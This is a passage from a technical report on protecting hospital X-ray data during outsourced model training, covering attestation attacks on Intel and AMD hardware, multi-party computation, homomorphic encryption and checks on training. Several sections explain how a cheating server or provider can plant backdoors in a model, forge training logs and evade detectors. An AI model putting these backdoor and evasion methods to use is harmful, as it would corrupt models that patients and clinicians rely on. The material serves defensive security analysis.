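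With this key, an attacker can sign an attestation report for any program on any computer. The hospitals would see a valid signature, the right measurement and current firmware, and would send their decryption keys to an unprotected machine. The GPU check would not prevent this. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU jobs without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even with a feature enabled that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

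Two attacks on DDR4, an older type of memory, came shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap used a similar list of ciphertexts. Battering RAM used an interposer to make two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker could reach protected data through the unprotected address. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail matters more because it works on DDR5, the memory in the latest protected servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack, and noted that changing software to resist it would probably be expensive.

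A lasting fix needs new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't correct the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel's older chips for personal computers used encryption that varied with each write, but they had to protect at most 512 megabytes of memory, while a server may have to protect a terabyte.

### An attack without touching the machine

TEE.fail requires someone to open the computer, but Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe an attack that works entirely through software. It affects Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, and undermines the firmware check in step 4.

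Each Milan chip contains a secret seed, from which it derives the key that signs attestation reports. The key depends on the firmware version, which runs from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip hashes the seed 245 times for version 10 but only 244 times for version 11. Reversing a hash is infeasible, so an attacker who breaks into version 10 can't work out the key for version 11. This design is meant to let AMD repair a flaw by releasing new firmware, but it fails if anyone obtains the seed.

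Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw in how the chip's permanent start-up code decrypts firmware. AMD had listed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. It let them load and run their own firmware on the small processor that manages the protection. This firmware couldn't read the 256 fuses that store the chip's seed, but it could blow them, which permanently changes a 0 to a 1.

They therefore blew one fuse, restarted the machine and looked at the signing key. If the key had changed, the fuse had held a 0. If it was the same, the fuse had already been blown and held a 1. Repeating this 256 times gave them the entire original seed. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

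A cloud operator can carry out every step of this attack, because it controls the host software and can replace the firmware remotely. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand exactly this kind of attack. AMD acknowledged that the start-up flaw was exploitable and published a notice in May 2026, and Shen and Qin released their code. Their proposed fixes for the fuses require changing the chip's design. Hospitals would be safest refusing reports from Milan processors, because a forged report could claim the latest firmware.

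The concern extends beyond Milan. In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed another software attack on AMD servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The attack exploits how the processor routes memory traffic as it starts up, and gives a malicious host full access to protected memory. When a firmware update can fix such a flaw, the hospitals need to require that version before they send their keys.

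### The operator owns the building

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks like TEE.fail from the protection they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position on memory tapping in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and on the Battering RAM attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), and planned no fix for either.

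This exclusion is awkward for the hospitals because the operator they want to keep out also has physical access to the hardware. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

Asad and colleagues reply that the recent attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. They acknowledge that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the hardware, and that the design trusts this company as the hardware's owner but not as the hypervisor's operator.

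This is less contradictory if the threat model lists the company and its staff separately. An administrator who works from home, or an intruder with that administrator's password, controls the hypervisor but can't install an interposer. The design keeps both out unless they find a software flaw. But a company that decided to read its customers' data could use its control of both the software and the building. Schneier's objection is therefore right about the company but much weaker for most of its employees.

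The chip makers' position can also shift. AMD's firmware now checks for one kind of memory trick when the machine starts. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD also announced fixes for a flaw that requires physical access, though it still described the flaw as outside the threat model. AMD could address both problems with firmware, but not the predictable memory encryption.

### Proving where a machine stands

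If the hardware can't withstand attacks by its owner, the hospitals can try to confirm that the machine belongs to an owner they trust and is in a guarded building. Ordinary attestation doesn't help because it identifies the program and the chip but not the location. A small firm could claim to rent protected machines from Google but run the job on a server in its own office, with an interposer attached.

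*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check based on the TPM, a separate security chip that records which software a computer has started. The cloud company issues a certificate for each TPM in its data centres. The hospitals can compare the TPM's record with the processor's attestation report, since both describe how the protected machine started. A mismatch would expose a firm that ran the job in its office and borrowed a TPM statement from a real data centre. The researchers built this for Intel's TDX on Google Cloud because SEV-SNP doesn't keep the running record of measurements that the comparison needs.

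Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. Every processor has a unique identifier, and an organisation signs a certificate for each processor it looks after. The hospitals compare the identifier in the attestation report with the one in the certificate. An attacker who extracts a key from a processor elsewhere can forge reports only with that processor's identifier, which won't match the one in the certificate. The check adds about 5 milliseconds, compared with the 300 to 550 Sakurai cites for a statement from a TPM, but neither delay matters for a job that takes hours.

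AMD issues special signing keys to cloud companies that register with it, and Intel similarly lets the owner of an Intel machine endorse that machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead has several independent organisations jointly keep a register of processors and their locations. They add a machine by majority vote after checks that can include a member seeing it in person.

### How much trust in the operator comes back

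Both research proposals assume that the organisation that runs the building is honest. Sakurai states this directly and excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own machines from the threat model. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because the provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue from a physical attack than it could gain. In a managed service like the one the ten hospitals bought, the provider also runs a simulated TPM in its own software and issues the certificate, which Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge gives a weaker guarantee.

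The argument from reputation has the same problem here as in the choice between honest-but-curious and covert providers. A forged report looks identical to a genuine one, so the hospitals have almost no chance of catching the provider themselves. The deterrent has to come from inside the company, where technicians, visitor logs and colleagues might expose the scheme.

| Possible attacker | Ordinary cloud | With confidential computing | With proof of location as well |
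|---|---|---|---|
| Remote administrator, or intruder with a stolen password | Reads everything | Needs a software flaw | No change |
| Technician in the data centre | Can read the memory of a running machine | Needs an interposer and control of the host software | No change |
| Middleman that claims to use a reputable cloud | Reads everything | Can forge reports with a key from its own machine | The false location shows up |
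| Provider, as company policy | Reads everything | Can extract a key and forge reports | No change, because it vouches for itself |

Proof of location therefore helps hospitals mainly against a middleman, such as a small company with rented machines. It adds little for hospitals that deal directly with the owner of the data centre.

Confidential computing is still worth buying in that case. The documented thefts from health-data platforms involved valid accounts, and a password alone wouldn't let a thief read the memory of a protected machine. A physical attack also takes planning, equipment and at least one person in the building. The provider would have no readable copy to give a foreign court, though a state that could enter the data centre might be able to make one.

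The main reason for caution is that someone who uses a physical attack to extract a key from one machine can forge reports for any number of later jobs without opening another. If the hospitals accept reports from any genuine Intel processor, their security depends on the worst-guarded one in the world. They should therefore accept only a short list of processors, named in the contract before the job starts, and require notice and a reason for any replacement.

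The hospitals could also ask for someone other than the provider to confirm where the machines are and control access to them. A member hospital could host the machines itself, but it would then have the physical access that the others worried about in the provider. An independent data-centre company with no interest in the X-rays would be a better choice, provided that it has no account on the machines and the company running the software can't get into the room.

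## Splitting the computation among several servers

Secure multi-party computation divides the training among several servers so that none of them ever holds the readable X-rays. Protected hardware, by contrast, decrypts the X-rays inside a chip that the provider owns.

### Calculating with parts of a number

The technique, like the Panther system, relies on secret sharing, which splits numbers into random parts. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 142 and all arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, so that 1,142 becomes 142. The hospital picks a random number, say 617, for server A and sends 525 to server B, because 617 + 525 = 1,142. Neither server can work out the blood pressure from its own number, because A's is random and B's could belong to any blood pressure, depending on what A holds. Real systems often wrap round at 2⁶⁴ instead.

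Servers can add hidden numbers without communicating with each other. If a second patient's blood pressure is 118, split into 804 and 314, server A adds its two parts and gets 421 after wrapping round at 1,000, while server B gets 839. Together these make 1,260, which wraps round to 260, the correct sum. Servers can also multiply a hidden number by a publicly known number without communicating.

Multiplying two hidden numbers, x and y, is harder. As *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) sets out, if the parts are x₀ and x₁, and y₀ and y₁, the product is x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁. Server A can calculate the first term and server B the last, but each middle term needs a part from both. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. A dealer splits all three between the servers in advance. To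 multiply 7 by 5 with the triple 4, 3 and 12, the servers do the following:

1. Each subtracts its part of a from its part of x. They exchange the results, add them up and learn that x − a = 3. This reveals nothing about x, because neither server knows a.
2. They learn in the same way that y − b = 2.
3. Each calculates its part of c + 3b + 2a, and server A adds 3 × 2 to its part.

The parts add up to 12 + 9 + 8 + 6 = 35, though neither server has seen 7, 5 or 35. The servers need a new triple for every multiplication.

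The dealer that generates the triples knows the mask a, so a server that colluded with it could work out x from x − a. The threat model should therefore list the dealer as a separate party. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), two servers can produce the triples themselves, without a dealer, but this takes more preparation.

### Why training this way is slow

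A neural network also needs functions that are neither additions nor multiplications. ReLU, which is common in image models, replaces negative numbers with zero, but a server can't determine whether a hidden number is negative because the sign depends on both parts. The servers have to convert the number into parts of its individual bits and compare those, which takes several more exchanges. They can process many numbers in one exchange, so the number of exchanges depends on how many operations must run in sequence, while the traffic grows with the quantity of numbers.

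In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted RoBERTa-large, a published language model, to classify film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. One party held the sentences, and the other held an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the published ones stay fixed. Training used only 32 sentences and 150 steps, but it took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party on a fast local network, and 27.7 hours on a slower network with long-distance delays. The adapted model was 86.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training.

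Training all of the model's parameters in this way would require far more resources. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier measurement, made on different hardware, of 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes per party.

A training step on the slower network takes 11 minutes. The parties make at least 1,200 exchanges in each step, and waiting 40 milliseconds for each reply adds up to about 48 seconds, so most of the extra time is spent moving data.

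Fractions also cause errors. The parties store them as whole numbers, scaled up by 2¹⁶, and must scale every product back down. The fast way to do this occasionally gives a result that is wrong by about four billion, and each training step does it millions of times. Xie and colleagues discard any step whose adjustments are impossibly large, without either party learning which steps those were. This removed about 10% of steps on the film-review sentences and half on longer Yelp reviews. On another task, keeping the faulty steps cut accuracy from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to chance.

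Earlier systems saved work by showing the data owner some intermediate results. Xie and colleagues found that the data owner could use the results from one batch of 32 sentences to build a copy of the adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. The earlier systems' security proofs still hold, because they allow the data owner to see these results. A supplier that wants to keep its model from the hospitals should therefore check which values a protocol reveals during the computation, as well as whether it has a security proof.

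No comparable measurement exists here for a full-size X-ray model, but *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) measured how fast two servers can run an already trained image network called ResNet-50. With one GPU each and a fast long-distance link, the servers processed about 0.36 images per second. At that speed, one pass through the ten hospitals' 100,000 X-rays would take more than three days, and ten passes more than a month. This estimate leaves out the calculations that adjust the parameters, and it is based on images 224 pixels wide, which have about a twentieth as many pixels as a 1,024-pixel X-ray. More GPUs and faster links would shorten the training time.

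Huang and colleagues also found that data transfer charges make up most of the cost. Moving the 67.4 terabytes needed to adapt the whole language model on 32 sentences would cost each party about $1,350 at the $0.02 per gigabyte they use for a fast connection.

Much smaller medical models are already practical. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Magara, Havemann and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise a common viral infection from measurements of individual blood cells. Two servers did the calculations and a third supplied the triples, so the hospitals could go offline after sending their data. Training took about 20 minutes at 5 gigabits per second and 45 minutes at 1 gigabit. The network diagnosed 68.1% of people correctly, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary version. Each test involved only six people,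 so the difference means little.

The technique has already worked for simple statistics on real patient records. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* describes a European pilot that split records from Munich and Rome among three physical servers. The servers could produce medians and frequency tables, but an administrator of only one server could not read any record.

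### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a single server calculate on encrypted data without the key and return an encrypted answer. It needs little communication but far more computing than secure multi-party computation, by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more according to *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025). Each operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and the server must regularly run a computationally intensive procedure to clear it.

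Some hospital studies report much smaller overheads because they encrypt much less. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026) summarises results from one of them, *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection*, of which Yüksel was first author. Encryption added an overhead of 30% when simulated hospitals held the same kind of heart recordings from different patients, 456% when they held different measurements of the same patients, and 58% and 1,200% in two mixed arrangements. Accuracy ranged from 97.1% to 99.9%, against 98.5% for training on pooled data. The 30% figure is not the overhead of training on an encrypted pool, because the study used federated learning and encrypted only what the hospitals sent out.

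Training entirely on encrypted data is possible for very small models. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network on 4,800 images of handwritten digits in 49 minutes. Its accuracy was 90.35%, compared with 90.41% without encryption. Language models are much harder. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) cites a measurement of 67.1 hours on eight GPUs for a model with only two layers to make one pass through 8,551 sentences.

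| Work | What it trained | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magara and colleagues, secret sharing | Small network for blood-cell data | 14 people, 20 passes | 20 to 45 minutes |
| Xie and colleagues, secret sharing | Adapter for a large language model | 32 sentences, 150 passes | 2.5 to 27.7 hours |
| Mihara, homomorphic encryption | Small network for digits | 4,800 images, ten passes | 49 minutes |
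| Measurement in *The Art of Mixology*, homomorphic encryption | Two-layer language model | 8,551 sentences, one pass | 67.1 hours |

Homomorphic encryption doesn't remove collusion from the threat model either, because someone must hold the decryption key. *SPEED* (Grivet Sébert, Pinot and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which hospitals send encrypted predictions to a server that combines them for a new model. The new model's owner holds the key. The design assumes that the owner won't share it with the server, since both could then read every hospital's predictions. It also assumes that the server is honest-but-curious.

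### Servers that cheat

Multiplication with Beaver triples is safe against honest-but-curious servers but not against malicious ones. In the example, server B could add 10 to its part of the answer, making the parts add up to 45 instead of 35. Server A wouldn't detect this, because B's parts look random with or without the change.

Protocols that protect against malicious servers attach a hidden tag to each hidden number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, which the servers also hold only in parts. If the key is 8, the tag for 35 is 280. A server that changes 35 to 45 must also add 80 to the tag, and it can't calculate that amount without the key. The servers check the tags before anyone uses the result, and they stop if one doesn't match. A malicious server can still prevent the hospitals from getting a model, but it is very unlikely to get an altered one past the check.

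This protection adds substantial time and network traffic. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, moving one job to a protocol for malicious servers raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. The job tested how well a small digit-reading network withstands altered images, so these figures are only a rough guide to training. An older study, *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020), measured training on digits and reports overheads of about 2.1 times on a local network and 2.7 times over long distances, not counting the preparation of the triples.

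Other estimates are less encouraging. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) estimates a roughly tenfold efficiency gap when most of the servers may cheat. *SecDVA* (2026) calls complete training between two servers with this protection impractical in realistic applications. Even a 3.2-fold slowdown would extend ten passes of the X-ray job from one month to more than three.

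The saving makes it attractive to argue that servers will behave honestly because their providers care about their reputations. Cloud researchers have long made this argument. *City on the Sky* (2011), which presents a system for sharing databases, treats cloud servers as honest because providers want a good reputation and have signed service contracts.

Jagielski and colleagues weakened that argument by showing that a cheating server could plant backdoors in linear models with little loss of accuracy. They allowed the server only to add errors to products, as server B did above, because this attack works against nearly all protocols designed for honest-but-curious servers and is the only attack that works against some of them.

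In a linear model, a server can use such errors to plant a backdoor. The model multiplies each pixel by a parameter and adds up the results. In each training step, the servers calculate how much to change a parameter by multiplying the pixel's value by the model's prediction error. A server that adds a constant to that product can shift the parameter by an amount it chooses, without knowing the parameter's value. Suppose it does this for a few corner pixels that are black, and so zero, in every ordinary X-ray. The model's outputs on ordinary X-rays stay the same, and training never corrects the change, because zero times any prediction error is zero. The model then gives the attacker's chosen answer for any X-ray with bright pixels in that corner.

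Such errors could also expose the people in the data. With logistic regression on the Texas hospital records, membership inference that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members normally found 3% of members, but it found 76% when a server cheated. If one in fifty of the people an attacker checked were in the data, the cheating would raise the chance that a positive result was right from 38% to about 94%.

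These results show that cheating doesn't always show up in the finished model, but they don't establish that a server could plant a backdoor in a modern X-ray network. Jagielski and colleagues simulated the training on readable data and added errors that a server could have introduced, without running the full cryptographic protocol. Their models were linear or had two layers. In a deeper network, a change to one parameter affects every later layer, and the effect would be harder to predict for a server that can't see the parameters. However, the researchers didn't try attacks tailored to one protocol, which could be stronger.

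For the ten hospitals, the cheaper protocols therefore protect well against a server that only snoops, but give little assurance that the model was trained correctly. A tender that offers "secure multi-party computation" should specify whether the protocol withstands malicious servers, and whether the quoted time and price are for that version.

### When one company owns all the servers

Neither kind of protocol keeps the X-rays secret from a provider that owns every server, because the provider would hold all the parts, as with Panther.

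Liu and colleagues argue that separate accounts in one company's cloud don't really separate the servers, because a malicious employee could read the memory of both. They add that customers who all trust one provider could let it run the whole job without the cryptography. If the ten hospitals had that trust, they could pool their data with the provider, with or without protected hardware, and training would be far faster.

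Splitting the data may be worthwhile even within one company. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out that when different parts of an organisation run the servers, there is no single point of failure and a breach is easier to detect. Most of the documented thefts began with an intruder who had a password for one server, and splitting the data would help against that. It would not help against an administrator whose account can access both servers, or against the company itself.

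Combining secret sharing with protected hardware partly solves this problem. According to *P²RAG* (2026), the messaging service Signal keeps the parts of a secret in protected hardware from different makers, so that a flaw in one maker's chips doesn't expose the secret. A provider that owned both machines could still attack both, and the memory-tapping experiments worked on both Intel and AMD servers.

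The usual advice is to rent the servers from different companies. *MORSE* (2024) gives a commercial reason why this should work. A provider that gave its parts to a competitor would also hand over evidence of a data leak, which the competitor could use to sue the provider and take its customers. The argument is plausible when a company approaches a rival uninvited. It is weaker if both companies gain from the data, because the one that reported the other would lose that gain and might have to explain its own role.

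*Silent Guardians* (2026) suggests using two clouds without telling either about the other. That suits the paper's own design, in which the servers never communicate. But servers that train a model together exchange terabytes of data, so each provider could see where the traffic was going.

Servers with different owners can still be subject to the same government or run the same software. Using Amazon and Microsoft together would not answer the French objection to Microsoft, because both companies are American. If the hospitals' managed service supplied the training code for both clouds, that code could send both sets of parts to the same place.

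| Where the two servers run | Who could rebuild the X-rays without a partner |
|---|---|
| Two accounts with one provider | The provider, or an employee with access to both machines |
| Two providers, running one supplier's unchecked code | The supplier |
| Two providers, running code the hospitals have checked | An intruder who breaks into both, or a government with power over both |
| One provider and one member hospital, running checked code | An intruder who breaks into both |

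Using separate providers costs more, and it also slows training because traffic has to cross between their networks. Liu and colleagues propose that large providers build small data centres next door to each other, linked by short cables, but they knew of none in operation. For customers without such resources, they suggest a colocation company, which supplies a building, power and network connections while each customer brings its own servers. That company would have physical access to all the servers. To protect against this, Liu and colleagues suggest either a guard for each server or cages that wipe a server's memory when opened, though nobody has yet built such cages for this purpose.

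One of the ten hospitals could also run one server, with the other rented from the provider. In the Munich and Rome pilot, two of the three servers were also the machines the two sides used to enter their records. The hospital running the server could not read the other nine's images without the provider's help, and the provider could not read any images without the hospital's help. The hospital would need a fast connection and staff to run the machine. If the group chose a faster protocol that does not withstand malicious servers, the hospital could also add errors to the model. The other nine should insist on a protocol that does withstand them, or accept that they are trusting that hospital with the accuracy of the model's answers.

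## Checking that the training was done as ordered

The multi-party protocols that catch cheating servers are too slow for the ten hospitals' X-ray model. A faster approach is to let one provider train on readable images and then check that it followed instructions. The provider can still read the images, but tampering is more likely to be caught than in an ordinary cloud, where the chance is close to zero.

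To check the training, the hospitals need a written order, which should fix the program, the images in each batch, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the random numbers before training starts. If the provider chooses the random numbers, it could hide an undetectable backdoor in the starting parameters and then carry out every step correctly.

### How many steps to recheck

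Suppose the hospitals' model trains for 20,000 steps, which is 20 passes through the pool, and the provider saves the model after every step. When training ends, the hospitals pick 60 steps at random, repeat each one from the model saved just before it, and compare the result with the model the provider saved after that step.

If the provider altered a share f of the steps, the chance that all 60 rechecks miss them is (1 − f)^60. With 5% of steps altered, that chance is 0.95^60, or about 0.05, so the hospitals catch the provider about 95% of the time. With 0.1% altered, or 20 steps, the chance is 0.999^60, or about 0.94, and the hospitals catch the provider only about 6% of the time. Both figures assume that rechecking an altered step always reveals the change.

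If the provider altered a fraction f of the training steps, the hospitals need to recheck about 3/f steps, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered step. This number doesn't depend on how long the training is. It is 60 steps if the provider altered 5% of the training, but nearly 3,000 if it altered 0.1%. If the provider altered only one step, the hospitals would have to repeat 95% of the training to have the same chance of catching it.

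Sampling therefore works well against a provider that skips work to save money, because skipping 0.1% of the steps saves almost nothing, but it works badly against an attack that needs few steps. About 47 false images were enough for a backdoor in Tamang's small X-ray classifier. A provider could swap that many into one batch of 100 on each pass, which alters one step in 1,000. Putting the false images in one batch might work less well than spreading them out, and the clean steps that follow might weaken the backdoor.

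The hospitals can improve their odds of catching harmful tampering by always rechecking the last stretch of training, since few clean steps come after it to undo the damage. They should also compare the delivered file with the last saved model, because rechecking the steps won't reveal changes the provider made to the parameters after training ended.

### Why honest reruns disagree

Two computers that both run a training step correctly can get different results. They keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding 100 to that gives 101. Different GPUs and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and the small differences build up from one step to the next.

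A checker therefore has to accept results that are merely close, which leaves some room for cheating. Repeating the whole training and comparing the finished models doesn't work unless both runs use the same random numbers. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, trained the same network many times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The finished models were further from one another than a typical one was from a model with all its parameters set to zero.

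Some systems remove the hardware differences so that honest results match exactly. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), several providers can then run the same job and a referee can settle any dispute, as long as at least one provider is honest.

### The same steps at several providers

Jia and colleagues accept that honest results will differ and look for results that differ too much. Their method works as follows:

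1. The client picks a main provider, which trains the model in stretches of k steps and returns it after each stretch.
2. For some stretches, the client also sends the starting model, data and settings to the other providers.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves. It does this by hiding parts of some reference images and comparing how the models' answers change.
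4. Honest models differ only by chance, so the distances between them form a tight cluster. The client finds the tightest cluster and runs a statistical test of whether the main provider's model belongs with it.

In the main experiment, eight of sixteen simulated providers each planted a different backdoor. Of the 120 possible pairs of models, 28 contained two honest models. Over 15 runs with different data and settings, the method gave the right verdict on 239 of 240 providers (99.6%). Its one mistake was flagging an honest provider, and it caught every dishonest one.

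Jia and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who knew about it. One lowered the learning rate on the backdoored data so that the model's parameters barely moved. This evaded a version of the method that compared parameters directly, but not the version that compares behaviour. It also got half of the backdoored models past Neural Cleanse, the tool that searches a finished model for triggers. Another attacker trained a clean model alongside the backdoored one, and trained the two to give the same answers on partly hidden images. The models' behaviour became more similar but stayed distinguishable, even when the attacker knew which reference images the client would use.

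The method becomes unreliable when results from honest providers vary a lot, as they did when the client set the learning rate ten times higher. It also needs about six honest providers to stay more than 95% accurate, and the providers must not collude. With three providers, the client can send each the same job five times, which worked when two of the three were honest.

The extra work is the number of repeated stretches, times k, times the number of other providers. If the ten hospitals used eight providers and repeated three of their 20 passes, they would pay for 3 × 1,000 × 7 = 21,000 extra steps, more than the training itself. If the provider tampered with just one pass, they would have only a 15% chance of checking it. Seven more companies would receive the X-rays used in the repeated passes.

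### Catching a provider that skips work

VeriML, by Zhao and colleagues, needs only one provider. A client can't simply name the steps it will check in advance, because a lazy provider would then carry out only those steps. VeriML therefore makes the provider commit itself first:

1. The client sends a random seed that determines the images in each batch.
2. The provider trains the model. After every step it computes a short code from the parameters, and it sends the client the full list of codes at the end.
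3. The client picks a few steps at random.
4. For each one, the provider recreates the model from a saved copy and produces a cryptographic proof that the step, run on the right batch, leads from one code to the next.
5. If the proofs are valid, the client pays and receives the key to the encrypted model.

VeriML's proofs take less computation to produce because they use a shortcut for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. Each proof shows that the provider's answer passes a quick check, instead of repeating the whole multiplication. Suppose a provider reports that the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), times the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), equals the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2). Multiplying the second matrix by this pair gives (17, 23), and multiplying the first matrix by that result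 gives (63, 143). The reported answer times (1, 2) also gives (63, 143). If the provider had reported 23 instead of 22, the last result would be (65, 143). For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong answer almost never passes if the random numbers come from a large enough range.

Proving that a training step was done correctly is still slow. For a network with two hidden layers of 128 units that reads handwritten digits, one step with a batch of 128 took 16.7 seconds to prove, compared with 1.5 seconds to do the same arithmetic without a proof. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds. With smaller batches, checking a proof took longer than doing the arithmetic, so the client saves work only because it checks few steps.

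If a provider claims 100,000 steps and performs 70,000, ten checks catch it about 97% of the time. Zhao and colleagues consider 10 to 15 checks enough, because a provider has to skip many steps to make a worthwhile profit. But if a provider altered 0.1% of steps to plant a backdoor, 15 checks would detect the change only about 1.5% of the time.

VeriML also relies on the provider not swapping the model after the checks. Zhao and colleagues suggest having the provider prove that the delivered model reaches the claimed accuracy on a small test set. This proof would expose a half-trained model but not a backdoored one.

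### Training logs and how to forge them

A simpler option, which needs no cryptographic proofs of the training steps, is to log the training and repeat parts of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for settling who owns a model and for checking work done on other people's machines. The provider saves the parameters every k steps, along with the settings, a record of which images it used and a signature of those images. A checker restarts from a saved model, runs k steps and accepts the log if the result is within a set tolerance of the next saved model. To save time, the checker repeats only the steps behind the few largest parameter changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forger would need large jumps.

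The log adds little to the cost of training. Saving a 100-megabyte X-ray model every 100 steps over 20,000 steps takes 20 gigabytes. The checker must be honest because it sees the images and the model. It also needs its own GPUs. If training started from someone else's model, that model needs a log too.

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed how to forge a log with less computation than honest training, by altering training examples until they seemed to lead to a chosen model. Fang and colleagues couldn't get one version of this attack to work, and found that another worked only if the forger could choose how often to save the model. They also found two attacks that take less computation and don't require control over how often the model is saved.

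One attack exploits the tolerance. Suppose a parameter must go from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.01. The forger writes a log of 200 saved values, each 0.005 above the last, and claims to have used a learning rate of almost zero. A checker that restarts at 0.500 gets 0.500, while the next value in the log is 0.505, so the step passes because the difference is within the tolerance. The forger does no training, and the attack succeeds even if the checker repeats every step. The other attack exploits the choice of steps. In each pass, the forger carries out five large, genuine updates and invents the rest, and the checker repeats only those five.

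Both attacks can produce a log for any finished model, so a provider could train a model with a backdoor and then produce a log that doesn't reveal it. Fang and colleagues stopped all the known attacks by making the tolerance smaller for smaller updates. They couldn't prove that this would stop future attacks, and argue that such a proof would require a better understanding of how training works.

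The hospitals are in a stronger position than a judge settling an ownership dispute, because they order the training. If they fix the learning rate and the batches in advance, they can see from the log alone that a learning rate near zero violates the order. They should also wait until they have received the log, then randomly choose which steps to recheck.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

The strongest guarantee would be a proof that covers every step of the training. The provider expresses the training as equations, commits cryptographically to the data and parameters, and proves that all the equations hold. Anyone can check the proof, typically in seconds or less, without seeing the X-rays or the model. If the cryptography is sound, nobody has to trust the provider or a chip maker.

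Allen and colleagues explain that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and it often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving the hospitals' 20,000 steps would take almost seven months.

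Such proofs now reach models of up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues list a system called VeriLoRA that proves one training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds on a single GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. These are fine-tuning steps, which train a small set of added parameters while the original ones stay fixed. At 249 seconds per step, a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove.

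Liang and colleagues report a shorter time for a model of the same size, 131 seconds, but their proof covers only how well the finished model predicts a test text. That time covers the main operations in one reading of a text of 512 word fragments. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the text, so the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The proof doesn't cover the steps that produced the model, so a backdoored model would pass as long as the auditor's text didn't contain the trigger. When a tender offers "proof of training", the hospitals should ask whether the proof covers the training steps or only the finished model's score.

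### A protected processor that rechecks the GPU

Protected hardware can also do the rechecking. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for older GPUs that have no protection of their own. It is meant to certify that a company used differential privacy, since a company that secretly left out the noise would get a more accurate model.

The GPU does the heavy work, and a protected virtual machine on an ordinary processor supervises it:

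1. The protected machine tells the GPU which records to use.
2. The GPU carries out the DP-SGD step up to the point of adding noise and sends back the average adjustment.
3. The protected machine rejects an average larger than the limit that DP-SGD sets for a single record. It then decides at random, and in secret, whether to repeat the calculation itself.
4. Only after the GPU has sent its answer does the protected machine reveal the noise for that step, so the GPU can't adjust its answer to cancel the noise.
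5. Training continues while the rechecks run in the background. If any recheck fails, the protected machine doesn't issue a certificate.

Numerical differences are a bigger problem here because the GPU and the processor do the arithmetic differently. A tight tolerance would stop honest runs, while a loose one would let a cheat push the model slightly at every step. Ge and colleagues therefore add up the small differences and stop the run if the total passes a limit. When a difference is unusually large, the protected machine repeats the calculation at higher precision, and it allows only a limited number of these doubtful cases. For an image network with 5% of steps rechecked, this limits the combined hidden pushes to about five times the largest change allowed in one step, with a 5% chance that a cheat exceeds that limit.

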